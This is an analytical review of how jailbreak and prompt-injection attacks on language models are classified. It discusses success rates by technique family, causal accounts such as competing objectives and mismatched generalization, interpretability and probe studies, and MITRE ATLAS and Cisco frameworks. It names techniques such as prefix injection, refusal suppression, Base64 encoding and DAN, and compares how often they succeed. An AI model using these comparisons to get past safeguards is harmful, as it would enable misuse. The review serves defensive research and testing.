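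Classifying by technique can also reveal faults in the test itself. Most benchmarks use language models to judge whether a reply is harmful, and Maple and colleagues warn that an overall accuracy figure can hide a judge's blind spots for particular kinds of attack. In the October benchmark, for example, Maple, Yucel and colleagues implemented twelve attacks but left one, from the misleading-context category, out of the results because of a limitation in their automated evaluator. If they had broken the results down only by harm, that attack's errors would probably have been spread across all the harm categories.

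### Success rates in a red-teaming challenge

MLCommons developed its tree mainly from published attacks. Giarrusso and colleagues also watched people attack a model. They recruited 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome for a red-teaming challenge, in which people look for a system's weaknesses by attacking it with permission. Each student had two hours with Minerva-7B, a small language model trained on Italian and English, and most of the attacks were in Italian.

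The organisers assigned the students to groups and gave them nine tasks in three areas:

- Data: elicit gender bias, ethnic bias or a privacy violation.
- Model: elicit information that could cause physical harm, information that could cause other harm, or false statements.
- Infrastructure: break an arbitrary rule set by the operator, reveal a hidden word or extract the operator's instructions.

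The tasks are attacker goals, so the challenge recorded both what the students wanted and how they tried to get it. It produced 1,364 conversations with an average of about three adversarial prompts each, and 185 of them (13.6 percent) succeeded. The researchers labelled the techniques by hand, using seven families:

| Family | What the attacker does | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
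| Data poisoning | Escalates gradually, or fills the conversation with bad examples or false premises | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Impersonation and fiction | Assigns a role or sets the request in a story or harmless context | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | Uses emotion, authority, urgency or threats | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Cognitive overload | Distracts the model or breaks the request into parts | 289 | 38 | 13.1% |
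| Goal conflict | Sets the model's instructions against its safety rules | 624 | 74 | 11.9% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims that the model is in a special, unrestricted mode | 100 | 11 | 11.0% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Disguises the text of the request | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| *Automatic attacks* | Relies mainly on triggers that a program found earlier | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| *No technique* | Asks directly | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

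The last two rows are not part of the taxonomy. "Data poisoning" has an unusual meaning here because the students altered the conversation, not the model's training data.

Every family did better than asking directly, but the table is a poor basis for ranking them. Many of the rates are close together, and some are based on only a dozen or so successes. Students also chose their own techniques, so a family's rate depends partly on who used it and for which task. The task seems to have mattered a lot. Students broke the operator's arbitrary rule 48 percent of the time, which is much higher than the rate for any family.

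Success rates also vary widely between techniques in the same family. Goal conflict had one of the lower rates, at 11.9 percent, but it includes prefix injection, which succeeded in 31.1 percent of the conversations that used it. In prefix injection, the attacker supplies text that the model should treat as part of the conversation or use to begin its answer. A tester who picked a different technique from the same family could have concluded that the model was fairly resistant.

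### Same principle, different trees

Giarrusso and colleagues also sort attacks by mechanism, but into seven families, compared with MLCommons' four. Some match closely. Both classifications have separate categories for disguised text and role-play, and Giarrusso and colleagues found the same broad types under other names in older classifications. Their "obfuscation", for example, appears elsewhere as "orthographic techniques" and "character-level encoding". This is reasonable evidence that some broad technique categories last, even though the names change.

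Other differences come from scope. MLCommons leaves out attacks that take several messages, so its tree has no place for gradual escalation, which belonged to the most successful of the seven families in the challenge. It also leaves out attacks that use other languages, which Giarrusso and colleagues treat as a kind of encoding. Persuasion is a whole family in their tree but has no obvious counterpart among MLCommons's four families. This difference is harder to explain by scope, because a user can flatter or threaten a model in a single prompt.

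Two careful teams can both sort attacks by mechanism and still divide the same attacks into different categories. A claim to have tested "every family" therefore means little unless it specifies which taxonomy was used.

A classification also has to cope with attacks that its authors haven't seen. The MLCommons tree is supposed to gain new categories at the ends of its branches, so that existing categories keep their meaning. If an attack fits nowhere, the maintainers look for others that use the same trick, add a trial branch and keep it only if it explains something the old tree didn't. Maple, Yucel and colleagues used the tree without revision in October, eight months after its release.

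Maple and colleagues illustrate this procedure with an imagined attack that exploits the limit on how much text a model can process at once. They suggest this attack might need a new branch at the top of the tree. But Giarrusso and colleagues already list a technique of this kind, which they call "context saturation" and trace to a report on a 2023 prompt-hacking competition. So the tree may not cover even every known single-prompt technique, and a new technique could require a fifth family.

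### Whether a taxonomy helps a detector

Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether their taxonomy could help a model recognise jailbreaks. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the detector and gave it 91 dialogues from the challenge, all of them successful attacks. They left out the infrastructure tasks because judging whether those users had malicious intent was too subjective. GPT-5 saw only the user's messages and had to name a jailbreak technique or answer "benign". It did this once without the taxonomy and once with it in the instructions.

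| Result | Dialogues |
|---|---|
| Detected both times | 58 |
| Detected only with the taxonomy | 13 |
| Detected only without the taxonomy | 2 |
| Missed both times | 18 |

The detection rate rose from 65.9 to 78.0 percent. The gain is probably not due to chance, because a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1 percent of the time if the taxonomy had made no difference. Detection improved most for attempts to elicit false statements and barely improved for attempts to elicit information that could cause non-physical harm.

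The cause of the gain is less clear. The test included no harmless conversations, so it couldn't measure false alarms, and a detector that labeled every conversation a jailbreak would have scored 100 percent. A long description of jailbreak techniques might simply make a detector flag more conversations, harmless or not. Giarrusso and colleagues consider false alarms less serious than missed attacks, but such errors might be just as serious for a company whose assistant turns away ordinary customers.

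The experiment also didn't compare the taxonomy with a list of harms. GPT-5 might have improved just as much if its instructions had described privacy violations, dangerous information and the other things the students were trying to get. The researchers had also refined the taxonomy using attacks from the same challenge, so it was not independent of the test. The result supports giving a detector some guidance about known techniques, but it is not evidence that describing techniques works better than describing goals, or that the guidance would help with unfamiliar attacks.

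### Attacks that combine techniques

Composite attacks, which combine several simpler building blocks, or primitives, are the hardest problem for the one-leaf rule. Maple and colleagues assign each composite to the leaf for its dominant mechanism, or set it aside for a future version of the taxonomy if no mechanism clearly dominates. The "composition and ordering" family doesn't solve the problem because it covers how text is arranged within a prompt, not combinations of techniques in general.

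The tree makes attacks look easier to classify than they are. One condition for finishing it was that every collected attack should fit exactly one leaf, and it met this condition partly because the most awkward cases had already been excluded. The scope left out attacks that combine several mechanisms with none dominant, and the search left out sources too vague to place.

Attacks that combined techniques were common in the Sapienza challenge. Giarrusso and colleagues gave most conversations several labels, so the counts in their table of families add up to 2,457 for 1,364 conversations. Single prompts may combine fewer techniques, since a student who sends three messages has more chances to change approach. But Giarrusso and colleagues describe DAN, a single prompt that succeeded in 7 of 22 conversations, as a mix of fictional framing and goal conflict. In the MLCommons tree it would probably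 go under role-play and templates, which would leave out the goal conflict.

It is also unclear what "dominant" means. One of the attacks in *JailbreakRadar* encodes the question in Base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters, and also tells the model how to begin its answer and what style to use. Chu and colleagues file it under obfuscation. They also tested Base64 on its own, so it is possible to see what the additions contributed:

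| Model | Base64 alone | Base64 with the two additions |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 15% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 | 1% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 74% |

The additions made almost no difference on Vicuna, but on Llama 3.1 the encoding hardly ever worked without them. If the dominant mechanism is the one that makes an attack succeed, the same prompt could belong to different leaves depending on the model. An annotator could avoid this by judging only the text, for example by choosing the most prominent technique. The label would then be the same for every model, but an engineer relying on it could repair the wrong thing, and diagnosis was one of the main reasons for classifying by mechanism.

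An alternative is to allow several labels. 0DIN's *Taxonomies Tab*, part of a system for disclosing vulnerabilities in AI models, lets each report carry one or more sets of labels, each with a category, a strategy and a technique. This keeps information that the one-leaf rule discards. But the totals no longer add up, as in the Sapienza table, and a successful attack counts in favour of every technique in the prompt, including any that contributed nothing.

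The one-leaf rule makes sense when testers build the prompts themselves, because they can limit each prompt to one technique and see what that technique does. For attacks from outside, several labels per prompt seem better, since attackers have no reason to keep their prompts simple.

### Whether annotators agree

Both approaches depend on different people giving the same attack the same labels. Maple and colleagues explicitly require this of their design, and they give each leaf a definition, an example and cues for inclusion and exclusion. Clear instructions should help, but researchers still need to measure how often annotators agree. Giarrusso and colleagues labelled all their conversations by hand but report no figure for agreement.

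In *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, an earlier version of *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had three people label 640 replies by whether the attack had succeeded. The annotators' agreement was 0.87, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This figure is not evidence that people agree on what kind of attack was used. Maple, Yucel and colleagues also describe agreement among raters, but about the safety of replies.

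GPT-5 was the closest thing to a second annotator in the Sapienza study. Giarrusso and colleagues asked it to name the techniques in the successful dialogues and counted how many of the human labels it found. It found 22 percent of the technique families without the taxonomy and 26 percent with it. For the specific techniques one level down, it found 14 percent without the taxonomy and 20 percent with it. The scores with the taxonomy are low for a capable model, but GPT-5's task differed slightly from the annotators'. It had to pick out the techniques likely to make the target model comply in its next reply, whereas the human labels covered every technique in the conversation.

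## Classifying attacks by the weakness they exploit

Some researchers think that classifying attacks by goal or technique is the wrong approach, because neither explains why the model complied. Even Maple and colleagues' tree of mechanisms sorts prompts by their visible features. If new techniques mostly reuse old weaknesses, a short list of weaknesses could cover attacks that nobody has written yet and show engineers what to repair.

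### Two causes of jailbreaks

The best-known list of weaknesses, from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), has two entries. The paper traces jailbreaks to the way developers train language models. Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection ("pretraining"), then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

One proposed cause is competing objectives. The same model has learned to produce likely text, obey instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes safety conflict with the other two. If so, an attack should work when refusing would mean disobeying an instruction or producing very unlikely text. Prefix injection tells the model to start with an enthusiastic opening, which is rarely followed by a refusal. Refusal suppression sets style rules that forbid apologies and other phrases common in refusals.

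The other cause is mismatched generalization, where safety training covers fewer kinds of input than pretraining. A model may learn to read an encoding or a rare language from web pages without seeing examples of refusals in it. Harmful requests should therefore succeed in forms that the model understands but its safety training left out, such as Base64.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 attack methods, many of them new ones designed from these two ideas, on models that were among the best of 2023. They used 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, and labelled the replies by hand. They also tried versions of some attacks without the ingredient that was supposed to matter:

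| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| The same, with "Hello!" as the opening | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| The same, with the rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 for both request and reply | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 for the request only | 9% | 0% |
| Base64 for the reply only | 6% | 3% |

The results mostly fit the predictions, but the numbers are small. On GPT-4, prefix injection succeeded seven times with the enthusiastic opening and twice with the greeting. The comparisons show that the ingredient matters, but they don't establish that it matters because two objectives conflict. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they had only "indirect confirmation", because they could not examine the inner workings of the companies' models.

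Mismatched generalization also implies that some attacks should get more dangerous as models improve. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't read Base64, so that attack succeeded only 3 percent of the time. GPT-4 could read it and was more vulnerable. A tester with a list of techniques that worked on the older model would have missed this vulnerability. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) makes a similar prediction about ciphers and rare languages, which often got past refusals but seemed to produce poorer answers, a limitation that could disappear as models get better at those codes and languages.

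The strongest evidence against focusing on techniques came from role-play. AIM, a popular role-play prompt, succeeded 75 percent of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack worked on Claude v1.3. Refusal suppression, which on this theory exploits the same weakness as role-play, sometimes worked, so Anthropic seems to have blocked role-play without fixing the underlying weakness.

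### The domain-based taxonomy

Two causes leave no obvious place for attacks that use strings of gibberish. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, added a third weakness and a category for mixtures. They start with all the text in pretraining and score each possible reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and, separately, for harmfulness. Safety training uses a much smaller collection, in which some replies count as helpful, some as harmful and some as both. The categories correspond to different regions, or "domains":

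- Competing objectives: replies that are both helpful and harmful, so that training pulls the model in two directions.
- Mismatched generalization: the parts of pretraining that the safety data doesn't cover.
- Lack of robustness: parts of the harmful region where the safety data is too thin, so that small changes to a prompt can defeat the safeguards.
- Mixed attacks: attacks that exploit at least two of these weaknesses.

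Three familiar families of techniques fit as follows:

| Technique family | Weakness | Why it works, according to the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Translation and ciphers | Mismatched generalization | The model can read the request, but safety training didn't cover that form |
| Role-play and persuasion | Competing objectives | A second task, such as staying in character, conflicts with refusing |
| Suffixes found by a program | Lack of robustness | A short, often meaningless addition changes how the model responds |

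Peláez-González and colleagues also divide mismatched generalization by where it occurs, which affects which defenses work. A company can screen a request in a rare language before the model answers. Screening is much less useful if the attacker can write the first words of the model's reply, but the company can choose not to offer that feature.

The table makes the boundaries look clearer than they are. Wei and colleagues classify replacing a sensitive word with a synonym as mismatched generalization, while Peláez-González and colleagues classify it as an attack on robustness. The two taxonomies also treat forced openings differently. Wei and colleagues put prefix injection under competing objectives, but Peláez-González and colleagues use mismatched generalization for the version in which the attacker writes the opening directly. In principle, mismatched generalization involves missing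 safety data and lack of robustness involves sparse data, but someone who hasn't seen the data can't tell which applies.

### Whether different jailbreaks act on the same internal signals

Researchers can look for shared weaknesses more directly in models whose internals are public. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, at each layer. Researchers can find a "direction" for a concept such as harmfulness by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. They can then "steer" the model by adding this direction to its activations, or subtracting it from them, while the model runs.

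In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) used this method to test whether jailbreaks share a mechanism. They collected 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and studied the most effective types on four models. For each type, they calculated a "jailbreak vector", the average difference between a model's activations for a request with the jailbreak and without it. They then subtracted each vector from the activations while the models processed previously successful examples of every type.

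On average, between 0 and 14 percent of the jailbreaks still worked, depending on the vector and the model. A vector from one type of jailbreak also blocked types that looked completely different, including types from both of Wei and colleagues' categories. As a control, Ball and colleagues subtracted random vectors of the same size, and 57 to 71 percent of the jailbreaks still worked, so random interference explains part of the effect, but far from all of it.

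Two other studies found effects shared by different jailbreaks. According to *JailbreakLens* (2024), every strategy tested weakened signals associated with refusal and strengthened signals associated with agreement, though to different degrees. *Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (2024) reports that different jailbreaks consistently moved activations out of the region that ordinary harmful requests occupy.

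In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations) to predict whether each attempt would succeed. On attack methods in the training data, the probes were right at least 70 percent of the time for all five models and more than 80 percent for three.

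The researchers then took the ten most successful methods and left out one at a time. Accuracy on the missing method was often worse than guessing and averaged under 70 percent for most models. The exception was a Mistral model without safety training, where the probes transferred better. Kirch and colleagues concluded that different jailbreaks exploit different features, although they note that universal features might exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

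The two results are compatible because the experiments tested different things. A jailbreak vector is the difference between a disguised request and a plain one, so subtracting it may push the model back towards refusal. That could stop several attacks even if each had avoided refusal in its own way. A probe, however, can learn shortcuts. On one Llama model, the median attack method succeeded 4 percent of the time and the best 40 percent, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising which method the attacker had used, but this would not help with a new method.

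Such shortcuts can inflate the scores of probes that detect prompt injection. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) scores probes by how often they rank an attack above a harmless conversation, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The median score was 0.99 in the usual test but fell to 0.87 when probes had to tell each attack from a clean version of the same conversation. Probes do sometimes transfer between attack types, however. In *BASIS* (2026), probes trained on any one of six types of prompt injection transferred well to the other five.

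### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* gives causal evidence that the internal signals for harmfulness and refusal are distinct. Steering along the harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without changing whether the model represents the instructions as harmful.

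Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals for three attacks on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each attack left a different pattern by the end of the prompt:

- DAN, which uses a persona, left the harmfulness signal intact but suppressed refusal.
- PAIR, in which a program rewrites the request until it works, suppressed harmfulness but not refusal.
- CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task, suppressed both.

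DAN could be read as an example of competing objectives and CodeAttack as an example of mismatched generalization. PAIR fits neither category very well, since the model complied even though the refusal signal was active. Ball and colleagues suggest that mismatched generalization could instead mean that a model recognises the harm but fails to trigger a refusal, in which case DAN's pattern would be a sign of mismatched generalization.

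Chua and colleagues then tried to repair the link between the signals. They fine-tuned the models so that harmful requests would activate both together, while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its reply. The table compares the attacks' success rates with those after ordinary safety training on the same data:

| Attack | Llama: original | Llama: ordinary training | Llama: HARC | Qwen: original | Qwen: ordinary training | Qwen: HARC |
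|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 15.7% | 14.0% |
| PAP (persuasion) | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| CodeAttack | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |

HARC greatly reduced three quite different attacks, as a repair to a shared weakness should. But ordinary training achieved much of the same reduction without targeting any internal signal. Its main disadvantage was that the models refused more harmless requests. On a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, Llama refused 10.9 percent originally, 23.9 percent after ordinary training, and 3.5 percent after HARC.

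HARC barely improved results on CodeAttack because it can only strengthen an existing signal, and these prompts produced almost none. Chua and colleagues suggest including such attacks when calculating the directions. This might work, but engineers would first have to collect examples of the technique, which fixing the underlying weakness was supposed to make unnecessary.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes an even clearer loss of signal. A probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of the 300 that an attacker had adapted to get past the defences.

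### Whether a weakness can be identified

The main objection to classifying by weakness is that people usually infer the weakness after an attack has succeeded, and more than one explanation may fit. The two original causes are broad enough to explain almost any jailbreak, which can be attributed to mismatched generalization if safety training didn't cover the prompt and to competing objectives if it did.

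Even Base64, the standard example of mismatched generalization, is hard to classify. In the 2023 tests, it worked much better when the attacker also asked for an encoded reply. Wei and colleagues took this as a sign that the opening of the reply influences whether the model refuses, which is also how prefix injection works. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) likewise attributes attacks written as poems mainly to mismatched generalization and those written as stories to competing objectives, but says that both causes probably operate at once.

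Examining a model's internals doesn't always settle which weakness an attack exploits. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, argue that each successful jailbreak may need its own explanation. Their method looks for the smallest set of internal changes that makes a model refuse again, which averaged about six changes on a Llama model. For one prompt, which claimed that the model was in "Developer Mode" and asked how to get illegal firearms, two changes were enough. One strengthened a feature associated with harmful requests and the other weakened a feature associated with harmless programming questions, so the attack had apparently worked in two ways at once.

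Restoring refusal also does not by itself establish why an attack worked. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) examines attacks that supply the start of the model's reply. Replacing the model's whole internal state restored refusal every time, but so did a control that used the state from a harmless prompt. Adding back only the harmfulness signal had a real but much smaller effect.

Weaknesses also vary between models, which makes them awkward to use as fixed categories. *SoK* (2026), which classifies prompt injections by how attackers construct them, therefore leaves out a group of "flaw-based" attacks that an earlier scheme had defined by model-dependent weaknesses. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) finds a pattern in this variation. Across 20 open models, a jailbreak was more likely to transfer between two models when their internal representations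 were similar.

Defenders of the approach can reply that repairs have to address the underlying weakness, whether or not the diagnosis is certain. The two original causes need different repairs. Wei and colleagues argue that more data alone won't remove competing objectives, because the conflict is built into what developers train the model to do. For mismatched generalization, they recommend safeguards as capable as the model, since a filter that can't decode Base64 can't block a request written in it. The same reasoning supports training defences on skills that recur across attacks instead of on individual prompts.

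Wei and colleagues also used the two causes to design new attacks that worked, so the causes are more than explanations after the fact. This answers the objection to them as general hypotheses, but it doesn't make the label on any particular attack reliable.

The reply is most convincing for weaknesses in the system around the model. If the office assistant had needed the accountant's approval to send documents outside the company, the accountant could have blocked the invoice without having to explain why the model obeyed the email.

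A weakness inside the model is harder to establish, so it is better to treat the label as a hypothesis. Engineers can test it by repairing the supposed weakness and then trying several attacks thought to depend on it, including some not used to design the repair. Methods like HARC require access to the model's internals, and Chua and colleagues have not tested theirs on closed models. An outside tester can record an attack's goal and technique from a transcript, but usually has to guess at the weakness.

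## Combining goals and techniques: grids and MITRE ATLAS

A transcript often shows both what an attacker asked for and how they asked, so testers can combine goals and techniques in a grid or a matrix. A grid pairs every goal with every technique. With 15 goals and 66 techniques, it has 990 cells, including many combinations that nobody may ever have tried. A matrix, as the US non-profit research organisation MITRE uses the word, lists techniques under the immediate purposes they serve. With 15 purposes and 66 techniques, it could have as few as 66 entries, each based on something that attackers or researchers have done.

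### Crossing every goal with every technique

The usual argument for a grid is that technique and intent are independent, or "orthogonal", as Rao and colleagues put it. They sort jailbreak techniques by the level of language that the attacker manipulates:

- Orthographic: the script or encoding, for example by replacing letters with digits.
- Lexical: particular words or strings, such as suffixes that a program has found.
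- Morpho-syntactic: the structure of the text, for example an unfinished sentence for the model to complete.
- Semantic: the meaning, as in a plain order to ignore earlier instructions.
- Pragmatic: the context beyond the literal meaning, as in role-play or pleading.

Rao and colleagues list three intents: leaking information, generating content that breaks the developer's rules, and degrading the system's performance. Combining these with the five techniques gives a grid of 15 cells. They also used templates to write 3,700 jailbreak prompts for four tasks.

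The categories in both lists overlap. When Rao and colleagues sorted the attacks from *Jailbroken* into their five levels, they put two of them, poems and style injection, under both orthographic and pragmatic. They also note that leaks and harmful content degrade performance too, so the third intent, performance degradation, covers only attackers who seek neither of those.

Independence in this sense means that neither label can replace the other. It doesn't mean that a technique works equally well for every goal, and if it did, nobody would need to test the whole grid. Suppose each goal had a fixed difficulty and each technique a fixed strength. The chance of success, p, would then follow from

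log(p / (1 − p)) = m + g + t

where m is a baseline for the model, g depends only on the goal and t only on the technique. With ten goals and ten techniques, a tester could try one goal with every technique and one technique with every goal, which is 19 cells, and calculate the other 81. Testing those 81 is worthwhile only if some techniques suit some goals much better than others. A fictional setting, for instance, might help someone who wants a description of a crime but not someone who wants the operator's hidden instructions.

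*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) used a grid to generate tests automatically. The grid crossed ten risk categories, such as fraud, with ten attack styles, such as role-play. A program repeated these steps:

1. Pick a stored prompt and a target cell.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit that cell's category and style.
3. Send the new prompt to the model under test.
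4. Have another model compare the reply with the reply to the prompt already in the cell.
5. Keep whichever prompt produced the more harmful reply.

After many rounds, each cell held the most effective prompt found for that combination. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on every model tested. Those models are now old, and the prompts had survived a long selection, so the rate is a poor guide to how an ordinary attacker would do today. Testers still pair harms with techniques, as MLCommons did in its October 2026 benchmark.

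The main advantage of a grid over two separate lists is that it shows which combinations of goal and technique are untested. A tester can see at once, for example, that nobody has tried encoded requests for private data. But the grid only shows gaps among categories that somebody chose in advance. The program in *Rainbow Teaming* could invent new prompts, but it could not add to the ten attack styles it was given.

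Grids also get large quickly. Hossain and colleagues' 14 classes of cyberattack and 912 rewording strategies make 12,768 cells, with an average of about nine prompts in each. Allowing pairs of techniques adds more cells. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs, so a grid of ten goals and ten techniques would grow from 100 cells to 550. An empty cell is also hard to interpret unless testers record whether they skipped the combination, tried it without success or thought it made no sense.

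### How ATT&CK files techniques under purposes

MITRE's matrix for attacks on AI systems copies the design of ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018, revised 2020) explain in *MITRE ATT&CK* that the catalogue grew out of exercises on part of MITRE's own network, in which one team imitated known intruders and another tried to detect them. Both teams needed a common list of what intruders do. MITRE built the first version in 2013 and published the catalogue in 2015, with 96 techniques under nine tactics.

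Strom and colleagues describe attacks at several levels:

- A tactic is the attacker's short-term purpose, or why they perform an action. One example is getting hold of passwords.
- A technique is how they achieve it, such as extracting stored passwords from the operating system.
- A sub-technique is a more specific version, such as extracting them from one particular part of memory.
- A procedure is the exact way in which a known attacker has carried out a technique, including the tools they used.

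The same action can belong under different tactics, depending on its purpose. Deleting files counts as defence evasion if the intruder wants to hide evidence, and as what ATT&CK calls "impact" if the intruder wants to hurt the victim. Strom and colleagues therefore treat tactics as tags and allow a technique to have more than one. An analyst who sees only the deletion still has to work out the intruder's purpose.

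The level of detail is deliberate. Strom and colleagues argue that models of an attack's broad phases don't show which actions an attacker takes or what data would reveal them, while databases of individual software flaws contain little about when or why an attacker would use a flaw. Techniques fall in between, at a level where an engineer can connect an action to a specific defence.

ATT&CK also favours observed behaviour. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it draws mainly on public incident reports, supplemented by research on techniques that resemble what attackers commonly do. Strom and colleagues want to keep out theoretical techniques that are so difficult or of so little use that attackers are unlikely to try them. This helps defenders focus on realistic threats, but the catalogue therefore tends to lag behind attackers. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that victims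 never publicly report the vast majority of discovered incidents, so MITRE also accepts circumstantial evidence that attackers have used a technique.

The catalogue has grown a lot since 2015. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks. Strom and colleagues never meant the catalogue as a checklist and call covering every technique unrealistic.

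### From ATT&CK to ATLAS

MITRE ATLAS applies the same design to AI systems. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a security training company, the project began in 2020 as a collaboration with Microsoft and others, and MITRE relaunched it under its present name in 2021. Fourteen of its 16 tactics come from ATT&CK, and MITRE links these to the originals in its data files. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers gaining access to a model, from sending queries to holding its internal parameters. AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as training a copy of the target model to practise on.

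The matrix divides the forwarded-invoice attack into steps. The outsider first writes the hidden instructions and perhaps tests them, which MITRE's *LLM Prompt Crafting* covers. The email then delivers them by indirect prompt injection. PromptRiskDB's third-party copy of the catalogue lists this technique under the Execution tactic. Finally, the assistant sends the document out of the company, a step for which MITRE added the technique "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation" in September 2025. An investigator can record all three techniques for this one attack, whereas a grid would have a single cell for privacy violation by prompt injection.

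ATLAS also lists mitigations for particular techniques. One mitigation for prompt injection is to log the AI system's inputs and outputs. The case studies in ATLAS break incidents down into the techniques involved, so that defenders can consider what would have revealed each step. For example, when Microsoft released its chatbot Tay in 2016, users taught it to be abusive, and the company withdrew it within about a day. ATLAS classifies this as training data poisoning.

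Some case studies aren't attacks in Howard and Longstaff's sense. CyberDefenders recounts one in which Microsoft's red team, with the company's agreement, targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, found inputs that fooled the copy, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have denied. The exercise shows that the method works on a real system, but not that any criminal has used it.

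In September 2025 MITRE introduced labels that partly address this problem. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define three levels of "technique maturity":

| Label | Evidence that the technique works |
|---|---|
| Feasible | Research or academic experiments |
| Demonstrated | A red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system |
| Realized | Use by an attacker in a real incident |

PromptRiskDB gives prompt injection the label "realized". The labels let a company with limited time start with techniques that attackers have used. They don't show how often attackers use a technique or whether it still works on current models, and one incident is enough for the highest label.

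A shared vocabulary helps even without the labels. The consultancy Thoughtworks found that teams without one often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise (*MITRE ATLAS*, 2026). MITRE has used the catalogue to quickly analyse new products, including the open-source assistant OpenClaw (MITRE, 2026).

### A tactic is not a harm

ATLAS combines goals and techniques less fully than a grid does, because its tactics are only immediate purposes. "Exfiltration", for example, means getting data out, however sensitive the data is. The tactic closest to a harm is Impact, which CyberDefenders describes as manipulating, degrading or destroying an AI system, or using it for harm. The last of these is as broad as NIST's "misuse enablement".

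ATLAS includes harmful content but doesn't divide it into types. MITRE's entry on direct prompt injection, *Direct*, lists generating harmful content as one reason to inject a prompt. A company that wants to distinguish an insulting joke from help with a nerve agent therefore also needs a list of harms.

The same entry can also be a goal or a technique, and so belong on either axis of a grid, depending on which system the attacker is targeting. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for using its model Claude in malicious cyber activity. They recorded what each user did with Claude's help as ATT&CK techniques. The most common specific technique was developing malware, which 560 of the accounts had done. ATT&CK treats writing malware as a technique for attacking someone's network, but for the company whose model writes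 it, malware is a category of harm, and the technique is whatever the user did to get past the model's safeguards.

The study also suggests that the number of techniques an attacker uses is a poor measure of risk. Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The number of techniques correlated only weakly with the score (r = 0.27), accounting for about 7 percent of the variation. The most dangerous group used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk users did. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out much of an attack without human direction. ATT&CK had no entry for that behaviour, although all 13,873 recorded actions fitted some existing entry.

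The users' goals were more informative. The 54 accounts that used the model for "lateral movement", or moving from one compromised computer to others, had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall. Anthropic's own score reflects how much the model helped with the attack, so it may be partly designed to be higher for this kind of hands-on work. Even so, a list of techniques clearly didn't capture how the attackers combined them. In October 2026 MITRE added AI-focused and AI-enabled techniques to ATT&CK.

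### Cisco's framework

The technology company Cisco tried to cover both the matrix and the harms. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, use four levels much like MITRE's:

| Level | ATT&CK, October 2026 | Cisco, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 15 tactics | 19 objectives |
| Method | 227 techniques | 40 techniques |
| Variant | 479 sub-techniques | 112 subtechniques |
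| Exact implementation | Procedures | Procedures |

Chang and colleagues don't count procedures because there are too many and they change too quickly. Specific encodings such as Base64 are procedures in this scheme, although Wei and colleagues tested Base64 as a separate attack.

Most of Cisco's examples of objectives are closer to MITRE's tactics than to motives, although Cisco describes objectives as the attacker's "ultimate goals or motives", which would make them broader than tactics. The list includes masquerading, privilege escalation and compromising the supply chain. Masquerading is unlikely to be an attacker's ultimate goal, and one of the techniques under that objective has the same name.

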